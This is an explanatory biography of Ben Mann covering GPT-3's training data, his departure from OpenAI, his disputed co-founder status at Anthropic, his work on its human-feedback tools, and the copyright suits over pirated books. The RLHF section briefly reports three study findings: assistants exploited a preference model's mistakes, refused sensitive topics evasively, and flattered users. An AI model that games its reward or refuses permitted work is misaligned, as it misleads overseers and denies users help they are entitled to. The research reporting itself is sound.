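# Ben Mann: from GPT-3 at OpenAI to Anthropic

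## What did Ben Mann do before Anthropic?

Benjamin (Ben) Mann is a software engineer who worked at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, before co-founding Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. At OpenAI, he was one of four first authors on the 2020 paper about the language model GPT-3.

### Early jobs

There is little public information on his early career. The Org's *Benjamin Mann*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Columbia's engineering school (2011), a start-up he founded, and jobs as a senior software engineer at Google and a software engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a think tank concerned with the safety of advanced AI. The entry does not name the start-up or date the jobs. It also shows him working at Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, which suggests that it has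 not been carefully maintained.

Mann has confirmed some of this himself. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he said he had been part of Area 120, Google's in-house group for experimental products, and had worked at MIRI for "a couple of months". The directory entry is the only source for the degree and the start-up. Another directory, LLMpeople's *Ben Mann*, also lists a period on the start-up team at Stripe, the payments company. But this comes from a homepage that is not the one Mann gives out and may well belong to another Ben Mann, so Stripe is best left out of his biography.

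Mann came to AI through books. He read a lot of science fiction growing up, and around 2016 he read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how hard it would be to make a very capable AI system share human values. Mann told Rachitsky that he "immediately decided" he had to join OpenAI, and he did. OpenAI was a tiny research lab then, and he knew of it only because a friend knew Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer.

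Mann worked at OpenAI twice. In 2025, a group of authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement sought his testimony, and his lawyers tried to block the request. *Non-Party Benjamin J. Mann's Notice of Motion and Motion to Quash* (Kramer, Scott and Malone, 2025), citing his own declaration, states that he worked at OpenAI briefly in 2017 and then for about 18 months ending in December 2020. That puts his return at around June 2019. It is unclear whether he worked at Google or MIRI between the two periods.

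The field had changed in between. Mann recalls that in OpenAI's early days, nobody there knew how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. One idea was to have many AI agents fight on a desert island and see what emerged. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that wrote passable prose, and Mann remembers thinking "this is how we're going to get to AGI". GPT-2 may have brought him back, since the timing fits, but he does not say so.

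### What GPT-3 was

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Given the start of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sentence and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses a huge body of text.

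GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. Brown, Mann and colleagues pretrained it on 300 billion tokens, as they describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to test how size alone affected performance.

The GPT-3 team wanted an alternative to fine-tuning, the usual way of getting a model to do a task. In fine-tuning, researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on thousands of examples of one task, then started again for the next task. Few-shot learning requires no further training. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt (the text that the model has to continue), followed by a new case for the model to complete. For translation, the prompt would contain a few English sentences, each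 with its French version, and then an English sentence on its own. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for between 10 and 100 examples.

It worked, but unevenly. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the best earlier score was 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. The examples helped by showing that the missing word must end the sentence, which a language model can't otherwise infer. The effect also depended on model size, as the same fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's performance by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%.

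On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% when given examples and not allowed to look anything up. The best fine-tuned model under the same restriction had scored 60.5%. But on Natural Questions, which asks for finer detail, GPT-3 scored 29.9% against 36.6% for a fine-tuned model, and it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model was learning a new task from the examples or recognising one it had already seen in pretraining. They suspected that the answer varied from task to task.

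### His share of the work

OpenAI's page for *Language models are few-shot learners* is dated 28 May 2020. The paper has 31 authors and marks four of them as equal contributors: Tom Brown, Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah. Mann's name appears five times in the list of contributions near the end.

| Work credited to Mann | Credited with him |
|---|---|
| Building the large models, the training infrastructure and the methods for splitting a model across processors | Tom Brown, Prafulla Dhariwal, Dario Amodei, Nick Ryder, Daniel Ziegler, Jeffrey Wu |
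| Pretraining experiments | Tom Brown, Dario Amodei, Nick Ryder |
| Collecting, filtering and deduplicating the training data, and checking it for overlap with the tests | Alec Radford |
| The test tasks and the software for running them, including invented tasks | Melanie Subbiah, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Tom Henighan, Girish Sastry |
| Sampling without replacement during training | nobody |

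GPT-3 was too large to fit on one processor. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the Nvidia V100 processors that OpenAI used held at most 32 gigabytes. So the team split the model in two ways, putting different layers on different processors and dividing the individual matrix multiplications within a layer.

A model trained on much of the web may have memorized the answers to a published test, so the team invented tasks it was unlikely to have seen, such as unscrambling words, doing sums with several digits, and using a made-up word in a sentence. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 produced a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which put the made-up verb into a roughly correct past tense.

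The one contribution credited to Mann alone is sampling without replacement, a small task that is easy to get wrong. A training program draws passages at random from a collection. If it puts each passage back after use, some come up twice before others come up at all, and after as many draws as there are passages, it will have missed about 37% of them. Mann's version repeated no passage until it had gone through the whole collection, which made the model less likely to memorise particular texts.

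Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, the original page for the Rachitsky interview, introduces Mann as "one of the architects of GPT-3". That is fair if "architect" means someone who builds, but the paper credits the ideas to others. It credits Amodei with designing and leading the research, Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would continue to improve, and Radford with first showing that few-shot learning happens in language models. Mann is not among the ten people listed as having written the text. OpenAI's press statement, also titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, calls him a software engineer working on "large scale data and infrastructure", which matches the paper's list of credits better.

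### How the training data came together

Mann's part is easiest to identify in the data work, since he shares the credit with only one other person. Most of the raw material came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues used monthly collections from 2016 to 2019, totaling 45 terabytes of compressed text. Much of it was junk, and they had found that models trained on unfiltered web text did worse.

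They first filtered the web pages, using a simple classifier trained to tell good text from ordinary web text. The good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages gathered by following links that internet users had upvoted. The ordinary examples were raw Common Crawl. The classifier gave each page a score between 0 and 1, and they compared that score with a random number to decide whether to keep the page. Their formula gives a page with score s a 1/(2 − s)^9 chance of being kept, which is 100% at a score of 1, about 42% at 0.9, under 3% at 0.5 and one in 512 at 0. The randomness was meant to let through a little text that looked nothing like Wikipedia or a book, in case some of it was useful. About 570 gigabytes of text remained.

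The team then removed duplicates, which are common on the web and often have small changes that an exact comparison would miss. Comparing every pair of documents word by word would take far too long, so the team used MinHash, which runs a document's words through a set of scrambling functions (ten, in this case) and keeps only the smallest result from each. The chance that two documents agree on any one result equals the proportion of their combined vocabulary that they share, so documents that agree on most results are near-copies, and a program can find them by comparing only these short lists of results. Removing duplicates shrank the data by about 10% on average. It also protected the text that the team had set aside for measuring progress, which would not be a valid test if copies of it were in the training data.

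Then they mixed the sources.

| Source | Passes through the source | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

The Common Crawl row shows how to read the rest. Training used 300 billion tokens in all, and 60% of that is 180 billion. Common Crawl had 410 billion to offer, and 180 divided by 410 is 0.44, so more than half of the filtered web text never went into GPT-3. Wikipedia, on the other hand, went in more than three times over. Had the team drawn from each source in proportion to its size, Common Crawl would have made up 82% of training and Wikipedia well under 1%. They accepted a little memorisation in return for better text. (The WebText2 row does not quite add up: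 22% of 300 billion is 66 billion, which is three and a half passes through 19 billion tokens, not 2.9.)

### The leaked test questions

Tests for language models circulate on the web, so some of their questions were bound to turn up in the training data, which could inflate the model's scores. The team tried to remove these questions before training. When 13 consecutive words appeared in both a test and a training document, their program deleted those words and a 200-character window around them. It discarded any document that this split into more than ten pieces. An earlier version had discarded the whole document after a single match. This was too strict for books, because a whole novel could be lost if a test passage from Wikipedia quoted one line of it.

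The program had a bug that made it fail on long documents, including books. The team found the bug only after training GPT-3, through the overlap analysis that the paper credits to Mann and Radford, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues reported the bug in the paper but did not say whose code it was in.

They could not fix the training data, so they measured how much the overlap affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, they removed every question that shared a run of words (8 to 13 for most tests) with any training document, then scored GPT-3 again on the remaining, clean questions. If the model had relied on memorized answers, its score should have fallen. On most tests it barely changed, even though the check flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the tests. For the two results quoted earlier, GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the clean part of LAMBADA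 against 86.4% overall, and 71.3% on the clean part of TriviaQA against 71.2% overall.

The score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, fell by three points without the flagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the team suspected that the flagged questions were just easier. They could not prove it, and marked the result with an asterisk. They did the same for the Winograd test of pronoun puzzles after finding 132 of them in the training data. They dropped five other tests that were almost wholly in the training data.

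The paper describes a weakness in the method. If the clean questions happened to be easier than the rest, that could hide an effect of memorisation. But the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly in test after test to explain so many unchanged scores, which seems unlikely.

### Where the books came from

Books1 and Books2 supplied 16% of GPT-3's training tokens, or roughly 48 billion. The paper describes them only as "internet-based books corpora". They have since become the subject of lawsuits in which Mann is a witness.

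Geman and Nath (2025) allege in *Motion to Compel Production of Anthropic Founder Records* that Mann and Amodei led OpenAI's copying of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2019 and 2020, and that the Books1 and Books2 datasets came from there. LibGen is a shadow library, an online collection of books copied without the rights holders' permission. Geman and Nath represent authors who are suing Anthropic, so this is one side's allegation, not a court's finding. They also say Mann joined OpenAI in January 2019, some months earlier than his own declaration implies. Saveri and colleagues (2025), who represent authors suing OpenAI, say in *Reply to Non-Party Dario Amodei's Opposition* that Amodei was Mann's direct superior there and that OpenAI deleted its copies of both datasets after Amodei left. Much of their filing is blacked out.

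OpenAI responded, in a statement quoted by Geman and Nath, that former employees had created the datasets, that it had last used them in 2021 and that its current models did not depend on them. In the quoted words, OpenAI did not dispute where the books came from. Mann's lawyers, Kramer, Scott and Malone, argued that he had been one member of a team, that colleagues still at OpenAI knew as much as he did, and that he had taken no files with him. When asked for relevant documents, he had found only a photograph of a whiteboard. A judge ordered him to testify, and he did so on 3 March 2025. That June, OpenAI was still declining to give the transcript to the authors suing Anthropic. In November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), another judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting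 the LibGen data.

### The work for Microsoft

Mann's own account is the main source for the rest of his work at OpenAI. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he says he gave Microsoft "a bunch of demos" to help raise a billion dollars, and handled the transfer of GPT-3 to Microsoft's systems so that the company could run it on Azure, its cloud computing service.

Microsoft announced its billion-dollar investment in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper came out. If the demonstrations helped to win that money, they cannot have shown the finished GPT-3, and Mann does not claim that they did. They more likely showed GPT-2 or some work in progress. His lawyers' count of "about 18 months" puts his return to OpenAI only around June, shortly before the announcement, but the figure is approximate, so he may well have been back early enough. Some of the demonstrations may also have come after the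 announcement, and Mann may have conflated the two six years later.

The transfer is easier to date, because it must have happened between the training of GPT-3 and Mann's departure in December 2020. Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to the model in September of that year. The two companies' engineers had dealings well before then, as Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a cluster of processors that Microsoft provided.

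## Why did he leave OpenAI, and is he a co-founder of Anthropic?

Mann left OpenAI in December 2020 with a group of colleagues who felt the company did not put safety first, and they founded Anthropic the next month. Whether that makes him a co-founder became a public question in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market. Its prospectus gave most of the shareholder vote to seven co-founders, and Mann was not one of them.

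### Three tribes

Mann recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to describe the company as three tribes (safety, research and start-up) that had to keep each other in check. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he says this always struck him as the wrong approach. OpenAI's mission was to make the arrival of AGI safe and good for humanity, so it made little sense to treat safety as one of three interests to be balanced. He remembers a lot of tension, and says that "when push came to shove" his group felt safety was not the top priority.

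He didn't name any decision that OpenAI got wrong, so we can't check his account against a specific event. He had also worked at a competitor for four and a half years when he said this. But he was fairly generous to OpenAI, saying its choices would make sense to anyone who expected safety to be easy, thought it wouldn't matter much, or put the chance of disaster close to zero.

Mann puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI somewhere between 0 and 10%, and thinks things will very probably go well. He argues that even a small chance matters when the stakes are so high, since most people would think twice about boarding a plane if they had a 1% chance of dying on it. In 2025 he guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide were working on the problem, in an industry investing around $300 billion a year, so each extra person could make a real difference. He may have been more worried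 in 2020, since he says alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend and to avoid harm) now seems much less difficult to him than when he read *Superintelligence*.

Someone could accept all of this as a reason to work on safety and still stay at OpenAI. The case for leaving depends on Mann's claim about OpenAI's priorities and on what the group thought it could do elsewhere. Mann says they wanted to do fundamental research on the most advanced models while putting safety ahead of everything else. They did not know if the safety research would get anywhere. At OpenAI they had tried a method called debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. The models weren't good enough at the time, and Mann says the work produced basically no results, though he says the same technique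 works now.

That experience is a good reason for a safety lab to build its own advanced models, since some safety methods can't be tested on weak ones. Mann is less clear about whether the group saw it that way at the time. He describes working at the frontier as part of the original plan, but a moment later as something they "tacked on". He also says they expected to have to choose between safety and staying competitive, and only later found that each helped the other.

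Mann describes the group he left with, more accurately than Lenny's Newsletter does, as "basically the leads of all safety teams". Daniela Amodei had been vice-president of safety and policy, and Christopher Olah had led research into what happens inside neural networks. The newsletter wrongly advertises the interview as the story of leaving "with the entire safety team". Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, left at about the same time but set up a separate non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Mann's group also included engineers such as Tom Brown and Mann himself, whose main work on GPT-3 had been data and infrastructure.

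### What Amodei and OpenAI said

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, led the group. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to commercial products, two popular explanations for the split. Amodei had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, including how carefully, and that arguing with someone else's vision from inside their organisation was unproductive. He thought it better to take some people he trusted and pursue his own.

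OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. It said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Altman wished them well. According to Mann, Anthropic did begin as a research company with no product.

Mann's and Amodei's accounts are compatible. Neither blames the Microsoft deal, which Mann had worked on. Mann's specific complaint is that OpenAI didn't put safety first, while Amodei talks more about trust and direction, with safety as one part of that. OpenAI mentioned no disagreement, only a difference in emphasis between products and research. Companies usually write polite statements when senior people leave, so this is weak evidence that the parting was friendly. Altman does not appear to have responded publicly to Mann's story about the tribes.

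ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes the founders as breaking away "with their own ideas" about how to develop AI. All three accounts support that description, but the claim that OpenAI neglected safety comes from the people who left.

### When he left

Sources disagree about the year Mann left OpenAI. Dina (2026) writes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that he left in 2021 with the group that later founded Anthropic. Rachitsky says he left at the end of 2020. Palazzolo also dates the co-founders' departure to 2020 in *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's senior people updated in May 2026, although she counts only seven co-founders.

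The best evidence for when Mann left OpenAI is his declaration in the copyright case against the company, which his lawyers cited for an end date of December 2020. He was describing his own employment to a court, so he had good reason to get it right. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the company was founded in January 2021 and Mann has been part of it since then. The two events were only weeks apart, and Dina has probably treated them as one.

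### The share that controls the vote

According to the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, investors on the stock market can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic also created a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, while all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, a company the co-founders set up to hold it.

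Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, lists its seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. All except Daniela Amodei and Olah co-authored the GPT-3 paper with Mann.

The seven members decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can win a general shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority forms, the share follows the split among Class A holders. In that case the public shareholders in effect decide. The Class F share carries no right to profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been in the LLC for 90 days.

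Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price that Anthropic (2026) gave when it closed the sale on 20 November. Based on other figures in Lichtenberg's article, that is about 1.4% of the company each, or a tenth for all seven. The Class F share gives them just over half of the general vote. It would still do so if they gave away almost all of their stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

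The seven founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters, but they cannot choose most of the board. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four.

### The footnote about Mann

In a footnote on page 248 of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder" and has been there since the founding, according to the passages Dina reports. But he is not a member of the Founder LLC and will have no say in how it votes its share. The prospectus's other references to co-founders do not include him.

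KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from the day after the filing, refers to Anthropic's "seven co-founders", as did several other outlets that week. They were reporting on a document that uses "co-founders" for a particular group of seven people, so their articles are not independent evidence about who founded the company.

Mann can still vote any Class A shares he owns, but these count towards the public's 49.9%. Anthropic also planned to give employees other than its co-founders Class E stock, which has votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits. Mann is not a co-founder in the prospectus's sense, so he presumably qualifies for it. If he had been an eighth member of the LLC, he would have had one vote in eight on how to use the controlling share.

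Zara Stone reported the omission in the San Francisco Standard on the day of the filing. According to Dina, an Anthropic spokesperson told her that Mann's role had not changed and that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Neither remark explains why he is outside the LLC. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is a reason for including them but does not explain why Mann was left out. He does not appear to have commented publicly.

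Mann's position could change. The seven can name successors in a confidential, ranked order, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has named him. When the share sale closed in November, though, the LLC had the same number of members. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, still describes it as belonging to seven co-founders.

### Seven founders or eight?

Anthropic has been inconsistent about Mann's title for at least two years. Dina's article, drawing partly on Stone's, gives these examples.

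| Date | What happened | Was Mann included as a co-founder? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Dario Amodei said at a Bloomberg event that Anthropic had seven co-founders | No |
| December 2024 | Anthropic released a video called "A conversation with our cofounders", with seven people in it | No |
| August 2026 | Anthropic created a leadership page | He was not on the page |
| 14 October 2026 | Anthropic opened its Singapore office and called him "cofounder Ben Mann" | Yes |
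| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic filed its prospectus | No, but the footnote acknowledged that people often call him one |
| After the filing | A spokesperson said the title was still fair | Yes |

The best evidence for seven co-founders is Amodei's count. He led the group out of OpenAI and presumably knows whom he regards as a co-founder. He also gave that number about two years before the prospectus, so Anthropic did not invent it for the share sale. The video is weaker evidence because a co-founder could have missed the recording, although its title suggests that all of them took part. The leadership page is very weak evidence because it shows who runs the company now, and Mann could be absent from it whether or not he was a founder.

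However, Anthropic itself called Mann a co-founder in Singapore, only 12 days before filing the prospectus. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) covered the event, and its photo caption also calls him a co-founder. This was probably not a slip, since Reuters had already reported on the Founder LLC in September, and the spokesperson defended the title after the filing, when the footnote was public. Still, saying it is "fair to refer to him as" a co-founder is more careful than saying he "is" one.

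Nobody disputes that Mann was at Anthropic from the start. The company said so in a filing to the US securities regulator, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The seven members of the LLC clearly have control, not Mann, who now co-leads the experimental product team Anthropic Labs.

The title "co-founder" has no fixed meaning in US company law. Being there in the first month isn't enough to make someone a co-founder, since early employees are often there too. But Mann left OpenAI with the founding group, and Anthropic still called him a co-founder after writing a prospectus that used the word for seven other people. It is reasonable to keep calling him one, as long as nobody takes it to mean that he shares in the founders' control.

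## What did he do in Anthropic's first years?

Mann spent Anthropic's first two years collecting training text and building systems for other researchers, much as he had done for GPT-3. He also built the software that people used to judge the models' answers. The text he collected included millions of pirated books, and music publishers are now suing him personally over them.

### An interface for judging answers

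In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. Their simplest method was a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaved well. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and went before whatever the user typed. With the prompt, the larger models behaved better and lost little or no ability at other tasks, while the small ones got worse at those tasks.

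The paper credits Mann with building most of the interface people used to talk to the models, and the software behind it that generated the answers. He also led all of the data collection, for ordinary text and computer code, working with Danny Hernandez, who led the research on data quality. Mann was one of the six people who wrote the paper, a role he had not had on the GPT-3 paper.

The interface showed two answers to each message and asked the user to pick the better one. Anthropic used these choices to compare models, and then to train them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes that training. It credits Mann with leading the design and construction of the interface and its infrastructure, and with helping to lead the management of the crowdworkers, the freelancers who made the choices.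 Jared Kaplan conceived the project, and Yuntao Bai ran most of the experiments.

### Training from human feedback

The method starts with conversations in which a crowdworker asks the model for help with any text-only task and picks the better of two answers at each turn. In separate sessions, crowdworkers try to provoke the model into saying something harmful and pick the worse answer.

The researchers then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices. It reads a conversation and scores the last answer. The prediction depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%.

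The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The assistant writes answers, and the preference model scores them in place of the crowdworkers, so nobody has to read them all. A program then adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

But the preference model makes mistakes, and the assistant can learn to exploit them. To see how soon this happens, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained assistants against one preference model and graded them with the other. The two models' scores agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which showed that the assistants were learning to exploit its particular mistakes. The team's main defence was to keep collecting new choices from crowdworkers. About once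 a week, they retrained the preference model and the assistant, then put the new assistant into Mann's interface for crowdworkers to test.

Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the conversations may not have resembled real work and nobody was trying to make the assistant fail.

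The assistant also had an annoying tendency to refuse to discuss anything sensitive. It had learned what to avoid from the harmlessness data, but that data contained few examples of handling a harmful request well.

### Constitutional AI

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to cure the evasiveness. They also wanted to do without people's judgements of harm. In their place they used a model and a "constitution", a short list of written principles. The method has six steps:

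1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harm. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. Researchers ask the model to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It replies that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. It goes through four rounds of criticism and revision for each prompt.
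4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
5. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model judges which is better under one of the principles. These judgements replace the crowdworkers' choices about harm.
6. The researchers train a preference model on the judgements and use it for reinforcement learning, as before.

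They used 182,831 harmful prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. People also supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, so the method still relied on some human feedback.

Crowdworkers compared answers from 24 versions of the models, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on people's judgements of harm. But the test gave the constitutional models an advantage, because the researchers had told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. The older models had learned from choices made without that instruction, and those choices had probably rewarded dodging. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new instruction and not from the constitution.

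Bai and colleagues also found that the model's criticisms of its own responses were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well when they skipped straight to the revision. They kept the criticism step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. With too much reinforcement learning, the model began telling people who asked harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

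Kaplan developed the method's main ideas in discussion with Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Mann was not one of its inventors, but he was one of five core contributors to the systems for pretraining and one of several people who helped look after the computing cluster. He has similar credits on *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a project that Deep Ganguli and Askell led. In about a year, he went from leading data collection and co-writing a paper to a supporting role.

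Anthropic still trains Claude on written principles, but the constitution it published in January 2026 is a long document that explains the reasons behind them.

### The books he downloaded

Books made up 32% of the ordinary text used to train the 2021 models, or 128 billion tokens, compared with 67 billion in GPT-3's two book collections. Askell and colleagues described the source only as "internet books".

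More came out in a lawsuit that the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed in August 2024, accusing Anthropic of copying their books. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's downloads in his *Order on Fair Use*, dated 23 June 2025.

| Collection | Date of download | Copies of books | Who downloaded it, according to Alsup |
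|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | January or February 2021 | 196,640 | Mann |
| Library Genesis (LibGen) | June 2021 | At least 5 million | Mann |
| Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | At least 2 million | Anthropic (he named no individual) |

Alsup wrote that Mann knew both of his collections were pirated. Anthropic's total of over seven million copies includes duplicates, such as five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Alsup did not say who carried out the 2022 download, so he did not attribute all seven million copies to Mann.

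These statements by Judge Alsup are not findings from a trial. Anthropic had asked him to rule in its favour without one, so he had to accept the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies. But the downloads themselves were hardly in dispute. Anthropic argued that it had needed the books for training.

Books3 alone can't account for the 128 billion tokens of books used to train the 2021 models. Its books would have had to average about 650,000 tokens each, several times the length of an ordinary novel, because the researchers did not use any text twice. LibGen is the obvious candidate for the rest, as Mann was in charge of the data and had downloaded it six months before the paper came out. Alsup also wrote that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of all three collections.

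Anthropic denies training any commercial Claude model on books from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror, according to Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) in a separate case. Both claims could be true, because the 2021 models were for research and Anthropic did not release Claude publicly until March 2023.

Anthropic could have bought books from the start. Alsup quotes Dario Amodei on wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Legal concerns later made the company less keen to train on pirated books, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. His team bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw away the paper.

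### Training on books versus keeping them

US copyright law allows some copying without permission, under a rule called fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Anthropic said it had used the books for one purpose, training, but the authors argued that the permanent library it had built was a separate use. Alsup agreed with the authors and reached opposite conclusions about the two uses.

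Alsup ruled that training was fair use because Anthropic had used the books to make something that wrote new text. He compared this to a person reading books and learning to write. The authors objected that models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competitors, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He said it would be a different case if Claude had given users copies of the books, but the authors had not alleged this.

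The judge rejected the fair use defence for the pirated library. Anthropic had kept books that it had decided not to train on, and planned to keep them "forever". Each pirated copy also took the place of one it could have bought. He treated the scanned books differently because Anthropic had paid for each one, and the digital copy replaced the paper one.

One objection to judging the copying separately from the training is that Anthropic needed copies of the books before it could train on them. But Anthropic also kept books it had no plans to use for training. Alsup went further and doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if they used it for training and deleted it at once. He did not base his decision on that view, so it is not part of the ruling.

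The ruling reflected badly on what Mann had done, since his LibGen download supplied most of the pirated library. But the authors had sued only Anthropic, so the order imposed nothing on him.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages, but Anthropic settled first. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Anthropic's bid to dismiss music labels' AI copyright suit* (2025). The settlement provided about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The lawyers could then notify authors and publishers, who could object or opt out before the court decided on final approval.

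Anthropic had good reason to settle. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement. For 500,000 books, damages could have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion. Because Anthropic settled, no jury decided whether the infringement was deliberate. Mann's knowledge of the sources would have been important evidence on that question.

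### The lawsuits that name Mann

Concord, Universal and other music publishers had been suing Anthropic over song lyrics since 2023. After Alsup's ruling, they tried to add claims about the book downloads to that case, because some of the books contained their songs. Judge Eumi K. Lee refused in October 2025, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can’t be added to music publishers’ copyright case against Anthropic*. So on 28 January 2026 they filed a second suit against Anthropic, Amodei and Mann. An employee who personally infringes copyright can be liable along with the company.

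The claims against Mann concern the downloads. Concord Music Group and the other publishers allege that he used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to copy LibGen. People who download a file through BitTorrent usually upload pieces of it to others at the same time, so the publishers accuse him of distributing their songs as well as copying them. Alsup had not ruled on uploading.

The publishers also allege that Mann first discussed the LibGen download with Amodei, Kaplan and other leaders. They say that an Anthropic team had called LibGen a "blatant violation of copyright" and Amodei had called it "sketchy", but that Amodei and others approved the download anyway. The publishers cite Mann's own testimony in the authors' case for this account, which makes it stronger than a bare accusation. They cite the same testimony for their claim that he had downloaded part of LibGen at OpenAI. They also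 allege that he helped authorise the 2022 download from the Pirate Library Mirror. In a paragraph that covers both libraries, they allege that he personally took part in the downloading.

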